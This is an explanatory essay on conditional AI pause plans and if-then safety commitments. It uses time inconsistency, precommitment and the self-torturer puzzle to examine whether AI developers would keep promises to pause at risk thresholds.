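# Time inconsistency and precommitment in conditional AI pause plans

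## What a conditional pause plan is

A conditional pause plan is a plan to stop or slow the development of artificial intelligence if specified evidence appears. For instance, an AI company might announce that it will stop training more capable models if tests show that its newest one could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and resume once it has safeguards against that use. Groups of companies can also agree on such a plan, and governments can write one into law. Most existing plans are voluntary policies of single companies, and the earliest date from late 2023.

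Conditional pause plans are usually built from if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place or the developer delays the work. The idea took shape in September 2023. On the 19th, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that included, as its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes it, a commitment to pause scaling (the training of ever larger models) or delay releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A week later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an outline of what any such policy should cover. METR wanted developers to name the observations that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, the protections they relied on and the tests that would give early warning. It also wanted them to say whether they were prepared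 to pause if a model passed the limits before the protections caught up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by mid-2024.

### The five parts of a plan

A complete plan specifies what the developer measures, the threshold, the required response, who decides, and what allows work to resume. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, went through an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. The example is hypothetical, so it is cleaner than any company's actual policy.

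The worry in the example is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have both that expertise and the desire to kill with it, and a model that could coach anyone would increase their number. Testers therefore need to measure how much the model helps a novice. Ideally, they would give determined amateurs some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group working without the model, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from laboratory tasks that copy the hardest steps with a harmless organism to simple question sets in chemistry and biology. Question sets were the most common kind of test in 2024. A model that fails them is probably useless as a weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be a good one. Testers can also miss an ability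 by prompting badly, or overrate a model that has memorised similar questions.

The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the plan requires a pause. In the example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open but offers the toll of Covid-19 as a reference point. The trigger is the moment when somebody judges that the model has reached the threshold. Because that judgement rests on imperfect tests, a plan can include a buffer and require action when the model seems close to the threshold.

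According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some companies consider marginal risk as well as capability when they set thresholds. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what earlier or rival models already pose. By that measure, the same model can count as dangerous one year and acceptable the next if competitors have released similarly risky models in between.

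In the weapons example, the developer must first put safeguards in place, and pauses only if they are not ready in time. It may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor even store such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

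The example gives the least detail about who decides. A company or a regulator could adopt the commitment, and a "red team" of hired attackers, perhaps from outside the company, would test the safeguards. Karnofsky found that two companies' policies involved the board or the wider staff in key decisions, and that companies intended to commission outside audits. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to follow. In the example, work resumes when the developer can put both safeguards in place, and the evidence for this is that the red team fails to break them.

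### Coordinated pausing

One developer's pause does nothing about a similar model at another company. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposes a scheme to deal with this. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers hear of it and pause related work too. They then analyse the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching a safety threshold.

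The pause in this scheme covers training the model that failed its tests and similar models, deploying them, giving users access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. They do not settle how alike two models must be to count as similar, or where the danger threshold should lie. A company would contest both points if a rival's failed test obliged it to stop.

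They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or an outside party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
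| Mutual auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last. They think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what companies might accept. They point out that even a developer under contract could pay the penalty instead of pausing, and they warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

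### Immediate pauses, bans and pacing

An immediate pause would start without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. In the best-known call for one, a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More recently, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

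Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional pause includes a test for resuming. If nobody can pass that test, the pause is a ban in practice.

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains without necessarily halting them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, but added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That remark has the form of a conditional pause plan but lacks most of the parts. It states no test or threshold,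 and Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

### Why supporters preferred conditions

In 2023, supporters favoured a conditional pause over an immediate one largely because more people might agree to it. People disagreed about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and those who thought it could disagreed about when. Karnofsky explained that an if-then commitment could appeal to people on both sides. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who expect it in the distant future, or never, can expect it to require little beyond some testing. Supporters added that a conditional plan does not require anyone to stop work already under way, and that a threshold tied to a recognisable harm is easier to defend to a sceptic than a cut-off at whichever model is the latest.

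Timing also mattered, because a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments and companies to hold the pause for longer. A pause imposed in 2023 with little political support might have covered only some countries, or only the largest training runs, and been followed by rapid catch-up progress. Looking back, Amodei similarly thinks pausing made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks that mattered.

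Critics replied that these policies let a company continue until someone showed that its model was dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model was safe. They also feared that a weak promise would use up the political will for a stronger one. A company that decides for itself when to end a pause faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale up before.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But "sufficiently" is vague enough that people who would never agree on a particular case can all endorse the statement. The compromise is also weak because sceptics accept it without expecting to have to pause. If the threshold is reached, they will face sacrifices that played no part in their decision to sign, and the old dispute about pausing may start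 again at the worst moment.

### How common the commitments became

If-then commitments spread quickly. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and the list of signatories later grew to twenty. They also promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by late 2025. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025, and they describe if-then commitments as a key part of these documents.

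The response after the "then" varies a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. In Bengio and colleagues' summary of twelve frameworks, OpenAI, Meta and the smaller developer Magic list a halt to development among their responses. Amazon would withhold public release until it has suitable safeguards. At the highest of its five risk levels, the chip maker NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee.

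In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. They acted on their promises by strengthening safeguards, which is what an if-then commitment asks for first. This is some evidence that companies will do the easier part of what they promised, but it is little evidence that they will do the harder part, which is to pause. Their written commitments are also a poor guide to whether they would pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions from them, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

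### Rules, discretion and the mast

Economists and philosophers distinguish between rules and discretion in promises of this kind. A rule is a response that the planner fixes in advance and follows whatever seems best at the time, while discretion means choosing what seems best at each moment. Discretion lets the planner use later knowledge, which is usually greater, but it is vulnerable to time inconsistency. This occurs when the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best for the planner when the time to act comes, even though the planner has learned nothing unforeseen. An example is a company that calls off a pause because it would lose revenue and market position, as it knew all along. If the company instead calls off the pause because new tests show its model to be harmless, it is responding to new information, so this is not time inconsistency.

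The standard illustration is Ulysses and the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive. He knows the song will make him want to steer towards it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore his pleas to untie him. This is precommitment, which means acting now to remove a later choice or make it less attractive. The ropes and the wax are a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking the plan unattractive or impossible. Ulysses is also a sophisticated planner, one who foresees what later decision-makers will do (here, his later self) and plans around it. A naive planner would wrongly expect to resist the song, and so would not have himself tied up.

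A developer with a conditional pause plan has announced that it will pause if its model reaches a certain threshold, but in most cases nothing binds it to do so. The threshold may also be miscalibrated, so that it calls for a pause when the danger is low or fails to when the danger is high. A strongly binding commitment would then hold the developer to a mistake. Any such plan therefore raises the questions of whether the developer will follow through and pause once its model reaches the threshold, what would make follow-through more likely, and what the disadvantages of being bound are.

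## Why a pause that was right to promise can be wrong to carry out

Economists have found two ways time inconsistency can arise, one while studying household saving and the other while studying government policy. In both, the best choice is the one the planner judges best. But a pause that is bad for the company may still be very good for everyone else.

### A planner whose valuation shifts with time

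Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of goods over several years. The person picks the plan that looks best today and is free to revise it later. Strotz found that the person will generally abandon the plan, even though their means and desires turn out exactly as expected.

The cause is the way people discount the future, giving a satisfaction less weight because it is further away. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason has the same force all year. But if they give the date less weight merely because it is months away, they will give it more as it approaches. This shift leaves a plan unchanged only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that something *t* years away has weight *k*ᵗ for some fixed *k*. Such a person gives 1957 the same weight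 relative to 1958 whether the year is 1956 or 1957. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a different pattern of discounting, which overvalues the near future.

A hypothetical example shows how this could undo a pause. Suppose a developer gives full weight to what happens now, a weight of 0.6 to what happens in a year, and 0.5 to what happens in two years. It is considering a pause next year that would bring a loss of 10 that year and benefits of 14 the year after. Today the pause looks worthwhile, because the benefits count for 7 and the loss for 6. A year later the loss is immediate and counts for the full 10, while the benefits count for only 8.4, so the developer calls off the pause. If it had used a constant discount factor of 0.8 a year, it would have favoured the pause on both dates.

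A person who sees such a change of mind coming can precommit, or can settle for the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments, though he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they also give something up to keep their options open.

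### A promise that other people act on

Strotz's explanation depends on the planner having an unusual way of valuing time. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the problem can arise without this. Their policymaker has a fixed objective that everyone agrees on, takes the whole future into account and understands the effects of policy. It still does worse by choosing the best action at each date than it would by following a rule. According to the background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), the article was one of the two that won them the award.

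In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people were certain the government wouldn't pay, they would build somewhere else. Because they know it will, they build on the flood plain, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it freely, but inventors who expected that policy would have less reason to invent.

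The general case needs only two periods. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the government's policies in each period, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what other people do, and *S* the objective, which depends on all four. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is history. The government therefore chooses *p*₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A government choosing *p*₂ in advance has to allow for the fact that people will adjust *x*₁ to the policy they expect. Its condition is

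∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ + ∂x₁/∂p₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour (∂x₁/∂p₂), multiplied by how much that behaviour matters to the objective. If either factor is zero, the plan that was best at the start is still best later. Otherwise, the government starts with a reason to choose the later policy partly for its effect on *x*₁, and loses that reason once it can no longer change *x*₁.

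Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, and that the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". The problem is that nothing induces a later policymaker to count an effect that has already happened. As Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the surprising part of the result was that it holds even without conflict between citizens, in a society of identical households with identical tastes. People also don't have to forecast policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how policymakers will respond to events.

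### The inflation model

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model unemployment, *u*, differs from its natural rate, *u\**, only when inflation, π, differs from the inflation that people expected, πᵉ:

u = u\* + λ(πᵉ − π), where λ is a positive constant.

A government can therefore lower unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the policymaker's problem in a form simple enough to solve in a few lines. Leaving out random variation, the cost in each period is

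z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where *a* and *b* are positive. The first part is the harm that inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which can reduce unemployment or shrink the real value of government debt.

A policymaker with discretion takes expectations as given and minimises the cost *z* by setting inflation at b/a. People can work this out, so they expect b/a. Inflation then brings no surprise and no benefit, and the cost is b²/2a. A policymaker bound by a rule would choose zero inflation, people would expect it, and the cost would be zero. But once people expect zero, the policymaker can do better by cheating. Inflation of b/a would then be a surprise and bring the cost down to −b²/2a, which is a gain. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the cost is 2 under discretion, 0 under the rule and −2 with cheating. Citizens may also gain from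 the cheating if taxes and other distortions have left employment too low. But no policymaker can cheat this way regularly, because people learn to expect it. The temptation to cheat therefore rules out the zero-inflation outcome, and everyone ends up with the discretionary outcome, which is the worst of the three.

Barro and Gordon went on to ask whether fear of losing credibility could do the work of a binding rule. They supposed that after a broken promise people expect discretionary inflation for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Cheating gains b²/2a now and loses the same amount next period. Since the policymaker discounts next period's loss by a factor *q*, which is below one, cheating still pays and zero inflation is not believable. The lowest inflation rate that people can believe in is

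π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

If *q* is 0.9, this is about a twentieth of the discretionary rate, and if *q* is 0.5, it is a third. Reputation therefore lowers inflation substantially only if the policymaker cares about the future. Barro and Gordon expect *q* to be low in wartime and inflation to be high as a result.

Reputation is probably a weaker constraint on a developer than on a central bank, which faces the same choice every period. A developer may only once reach a threshold where pausing would set it back badly. If it also believes that the next year of competition will settle who leads the industry, it has little reason to protect its credibility for the years after that. Barro and Gordon's reputational mechanism fails if everyone knows in advance which period will be the last.

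### What a believed pause promise is worth

A promise to pause resembles a promise of zero inflation because other people can act on it before the developer has to do anything. Rivals who expect the developer to stop at the threshold may feel less need to rush there. Governments and customers may trust the developer more, and researchers who worry about safety may be readier to work for it. The promise can also bring forward spending on safeguards, because staff and outside firms who believe it know the developer will need safeguards to end the pause. By the time the trigger comes, the developer has already hired the researchers and benefited from its rivals' restraint, and calling off the pause does not undo any of that.

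The size of these gains is conjecture, and the developer could lose some of them by breaking its promise. Researchers can resign, and rivals can speed up again. That risk gives the developer a reason to carry out the pause, so the argument against doing so applies in full only to gains that others can't take back.

Disbelief may also make a pause more damaging. Customers who are sure that the developer won't pause can build their businesses around its next model, much as the householders build on the flood plain, and each one that does has more to lose if the developer pauses after all.

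Outsiders have had fairly weak grounds to believe that developers would pause as promised. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on halting development when safeguards fall short. None got more than 50%, and eight got 25% or less. OpenAI's promise to halt did not address withdrawing models already in use. Elon Musk's company xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to decide whether to act once the trigger is reached.

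### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 3 from being believed. When the trigger comes, it would lose 5 by pausing but prevent harm that it counts as a loss of 4. For simplicity, suppose also that it keeps the 3 whether or not it pauses.

| Do others believe the promise? | What the developer does at the trigger | Gain from being believed | Cost of pausing | Harm averted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
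| Yes | Pauses | 3 | −5 | 4 | 2 |
| Yes | Continues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No | Pauses | 0 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| No | Continues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the trigger, a promise that the developer will keep is worth making because it nets 2, while making no promise nets 0. At the trigger, the developer already has the 3, so it compares only a cost of 5 with a benefit of 4, and continuing is better by 1. Observers who can do this calculation will foresee the result and never grant the 3. The developer ends up with 0, although it would have preferred 2 and nobody has made an error. The 3 corresponds to the added term in Kydland and Prescott's second equation.

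The outcomes also rank in the same order as Barro and Gordon's, with cheating at 3, the rule at 2 and discretion at 0. The gap at the trigger is only 1, so a small penalty would close it, as would a backlash that removed more than a third of the benefit gained from the promise.

Time inconsistency arises here only if the developer would lose between 4 and 7 by pausing, which is more than the harm averted but less than the harm averted plus the value of being believed. If it would lose less than 4, it would pause without having promised anything. If it would lose more than 7, it would do better not to make the promise.

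That range assumes that the trigger is certain to come. Suppose instead that the developer sees only a one-in-five chance of ever reaching the threshold. It receives the 3 in any case and will probably never have to pause. Even if pausing would mean a loss of 15, making continuing better by 11 once the threshold is reached, the developer still gains 0.8 on average by promising to pause (3 minus a fifth of 11). A remote threshold therefore makes it reasonable to promise a large sacrifice, but the developer will have a correspondingly large temptation to back out if the threshold is reached. Sceptics who sign pause commitments without expecting to have to pause are in roughly this position.

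The figure of 4 is the developer's own valuation of the harm. If the public put the same harm at 40, it would want the pause regardless of what the promise had gained, and it would object to the developer's priorities as well as to its failure to keep its promise.

### Three reversals that look alike

A developer that calls off a pause will probably say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes it will be right. The reversal might come from new information, a change in the developer's preferences or in who decides, or time inconsistency. These causes look the same to outsiders, who see that the developer said it would stop and then didn't.

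The test for new information is whether the developer would still have made the promise if it had known then what it knows now. If further tests show that the pause would avert harm worth only 1, keeping the promise would net −1, which is worse than never having made it. The developer would not have promised to pause in that case, so it is responding to information if it skips the pause (the threshold has given a false alarm). If the harm turns out to be 3 instead of 4, the promise still nets 1, and the developer would still have made it. That milder good news has only added to a temptation that was there before. Kydland and Prescott did not regard uncertainty as the central issue, because a planner can always write a plan as a set of responses to whatever people later observe. A conditional pause plan already takes that form.

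Identifying a change in preferences or personnel requires a different question: what would the people who made the promise do if they had today's facts and the values they held at the time? Suppose the founders valued averting the harm at 6 and the pause has a cost of 5. They would pause even if they had promised nothing. A new board that values averting the same harm at 4 will continue, and the reason is the change of board. Strotz's impatient planner is a case of time inconsistency, even though the planner's valuation also changes between the two dates. That change follows a pattern that was part of the planner's preferences from the start, so the same person would do the same thing if put in the same position again.

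A reversal is due to time inconsistency if the developer, knowing today's facts, would make the same promise again, and the same people with the same values would break it again. Such a reversal is predictable on the day of the promise by working out what choice the developer will face at the trigger. The useful evidence is therefore what the developer wrote at the time about the revenue it stood to lose and how it expected its rivals to act. A rival's refusal to pause is new information only if the developer had reason to think the rival would pause too.

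A company may abandon a promised pause for several reasons at once, and it has an obvious motive to attribute the reversal entirely to new information. Identifying the causes still matters because they have different remedies. Better tests reduce false alarms, and rules about who sits on the board can limit the effect of a change in personnel, but neither changes the trade-off the original planners will face when the pause is triggered. Observers deciding whether to believe a promise must allow for every reversal they can foresee, including one caused by a change of leadership. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately affects people's expectations and therefore their behaviour.

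### Keeping a plan without outside help

The developer in the worked example would be better off by 2 if it could simply decide to pause and stick to it. Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational agent can do that, and much of the argument is about a thought experiment that Kavka devised in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983).

A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. You may not set up a penalty for not drinking, such as hiring a hitman to kill you or promising your savings to a political party you detest, and you may not have a hypnotist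 implant the intention.

Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink can't really intend to. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because intentions are dispositions based on reasons for acting. Here the money gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. He had earlier raised the same difficulty about nuclear deterrence, where the intention is conditional, as it is in a pause plan.

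Unlike drinking the toxin, the pause in the worked example does some good. It averts harm worth 4 but brings a loss of 5, so although the developer has a reason to intend to pause, it has more reason not to pause when the time comes.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that you should drink the toxin. His main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before a neighbour's. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. Gauthier blames this result on the view that a rational person judges every action by its consequences from that moment on. Gauthier would instead judge whole ways of deliberating, by the opportunities they create as well as the actions they lead to. Someone who reliably honours assurances can make agreements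 that an unreliable person can't.

Gauthier's test is whether keeping an assurance leaves the agent better off than giving none would have done. The developer gets 2 by keeping its promise and would have got 0 by making none, so by this test it should pause. If the loss from pausing turned out to be 8, keeping the promise would leave the developer with −1, and Gauthier would call the assurance foolish and release the developer from it. He also sets aside cases where people change their minds because the facts or their values have changed, so his argument concerns time inconsistency in the strict sense.

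Gauthier answers those who think it mad to drink the toxin by imagining a machine. Suppose you could have yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin in the morning, and suppose the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention. Becoming a millionaire would be worth the uncomfortable night. Gauthier argues that it must then be even more rational to decide to drink the toxin and skip the night on the couch. By the same reasoning, a developer that would pay for an expensive commitment device should be able to save the money by resolving to pause.

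But the straps work because they remove the choice in the morning, while a resolution leaves it open. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects Gauthier's argument on the ground that a rational intention to act does not make the act itself rational.

Gauthier's test is also little help with promises about unlikely events. It was sensible for the developer to promise a pause that would lower its payoff by 15, because there was only a one-in-five chance of having to carry it out. But once the trigger comes, keeping the promise leaves the developer with −8, far worse than if it had promised nothing, so under the test it may abandon the promise in the emergency the promise was meant for. Gauthier faces a similar problem with threats. People who make a threat hope never to carry it out, and doing so normally leaves them worse off than if they had made no threat,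 so by this test a rational agent could not sincerely make one. He goes on to consider general policies as well as single commitments, so this may not be his final position.

McClennen reaches a conclusion like Gauthier's through what he calls resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and then acting on it because one has adopted it. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) applies this argument to constitutions. He argues that people gain from treating rules as real constraints, but that the standard theory of rational choice lets them treat a rule only as a maxim, which leaves them with a second-best outcome. Mele (1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's solutions in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. The dispute is over whether the gains from being a certain kind of agent can justify an act that, taken by itself, does the agent more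 harm than good. Gauthier and McClennen think they can, while their critics think the gains show only that it would be useful to be such an agent.

Michael Bratman takes a position between resolute choice and its main rival. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, he thinks resolute choice makes plans too rigid, while the rival cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan when another option looks better at the moment. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) starts from the observation that people settle on partial plans in advance to organise their own lives and coordinate with others. As Hinchman (2017) explains Bratman's test in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, a plan can rationally survive a shift in preferences if you don't expect to look back at its end and regret having carried it out. You would regret drinking the toxin, so Bratman,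 unlike Gauthier, thinks you should not drink it. You would probably not regret having resisted a passing temptation.

This test separates the two mechanisms that the economists found. The impatient developer gives up benefits of 14 to avoid a loss of 10 because the loss temporarily seems larger. If it paused as planned, it could later look back on both and be glad it had, so by Bratman's standard it has good reason to stick to its plan. The developer in the 3-5-4 example would regret pausing, because it would have lost 5 to gain something worth 4 to it, and it would have had the 3 anyway. The test therefore gives it no reason to go through with a pause.

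In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman also defends not reopening questions at all. He argues that because people have limited time and attention, a habit of leaving plans alone can be rational even though it sometimes leads to a worse choice. He restricts the argument to avoid rule-worship, which is following a rule for its own sake when breaking it would plainly do more good. Such habits work best for decisions people make without deliberating, and a company would certainly deliberate before halting its main line of business.

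Even if Gauthier is right about individuals, a company is less likely to have this kind of resolve. The people who made the promise may have left by the time the trigger is met, and their successors will answer to investors and staff. The resolve also brings no benefit unless outsiders recognise it. Kavka's billionaire has a machine that reads intentions, but rivals and recruits have only the company's documents and past conduct, which may not be enough to tell a developer that would keep its word from one that wouldn't. A developer that fully intends to pause may therefore still have to make breaking the promise visibly damaging to itself before anyone grants it the 3.

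## How thresholds give way one small step at a time

So far, we have treated the trigger as a definite moment when a developer either pauses or breaks its promise. But a developer can also pass its threshold through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, without deciding to abandon it.

### The self-torturer

The best-known puzzle about decisions of this kind is from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, with a dial that sets the voltage. At zero she feels nothing. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the dial up one setting, and she can never turn it back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so each turn seems to earn her money without adding pain. But at the highest settings she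 is in unbearable pain and would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

Her problem is that she prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers zero to the highest. Her tastes don't change, unlike those of Strotz's impatient planner, and nobody has relied on a promise she made.

Bratman advises her to choose a stopping point in advance, say setting 25, and keep to it. He expects that if she goes past 25, she will have little reason to stop anywhere else, so she will continue to the top setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person knows the top setting is unacceptable, so she could stop at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who advises her to pick a stopping point at random from a range she knows is safe.

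Their own answer rests on what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article before going back to work and still finish the book, but not if they do so every time. The self-torturer has two such projects, living a life fairly free of pain and making enough money. Together they require her to stop at some acceptable setting, but not at any particular one. They also permit her to refuse the money at a given step even though that step, taken alone, is worth it. A series of choices can therefore be irrational although no single choice in it is. If that is right, a board that reviews each model release separately may find nothing wrong with any of them and still end up in a situation it would never have agreed to.

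Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy instead think the mistake lies in the single steps, because neighbouring settings do differ. If the woman tried the settings many times in different orders, she might call one of them "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, which is evidence that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Better measurement doesn't help the smoker find a place to stop, because every choice is the same as the last. Model releases could be like this. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten releases would be nearly 10%, but the tenth decision would look just like the first.

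The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, so a little more pain is always a little worse. On that view, if a hundred steps together do more harm than the money is worth, the average step also does more harm than its payment is worth, even if no one can feel it. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, contends that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails even for the self-torturer. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each step may be better than stopping but denies that the self-torturer should always take it. White (2017) finds both the plan-based answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer incomplete.

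Whether a company should stop at its line depends largely on whether it would really stop a little later if it didn't. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the self-torturer should keep to her plan if the only alternative is to slide to the end. They doubt that a rational person is in that position, but a developer may well be. The self-torturer will notice when she starts to hurt badly, whereas a developer might get no comparable warning before a catastrophe, and the people who meant to stop at 26 may have left by then. This makes a bright line, a limit that everyone can see and nobody reargues at each step, more useful to a developer than to her.

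### Ten small releases

Suppose a developer starts with no risk and makes ten releases, each adding one point of risk. Its tests cannot detect a rise of less than two points. If it compares each release only with the last, it never detects a rise and approves all ten. If it has a fixed limit of five points of total risk, the sixth release exceeds it.

Even with a fixed limit, the developer has to decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. If it stops only when the tests show that a model is over the limit, it stops at the seventh release, because the sixth is only one point over and the tests cannot detect so small a difference. If it instead requires proof that a model is below the limit, it stops at the fourth, which is too close to five for the tests to distinguish.

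| Rule | Release at which the developer stops |
|---|---|
| Stop if tests show a rise since the last release | Never |
| Stop if tests show that total risk is above five | Seventh |
| Stop if total risk is above five, with perfect tests | Sixth |
| Stop unless tests show that total risk is below five | Fourth |

The developer could detect the rise with its existing tests by comparing each model with the one two versions earlier. Real risk isn't measured in points, and capabilities can jump. But developers do have to make the two choices in the table: what to compare a new model with, and who has to prove what.

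### Comparing with earlier and rival models

The case for judging marginal risk is strong when a developer considers one release by itself. If a rival already sells a model that gives equally good weapons advice, withholding a second one prevents little harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, the industry group Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

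Small increases in risk become a problem when they are repeated. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each one point riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, risk has risen by ten points, yet each company can truthfully say that it never added more than one point at a time. Each has also helped raise the baseline against which it judges its next model.

Several frameworks leave room for this. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company justify a deployment by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues could not find this provision in the second version. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a model that only matches a dangerous rival might never reach it. Anthropic had a clause that let it lower its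 safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

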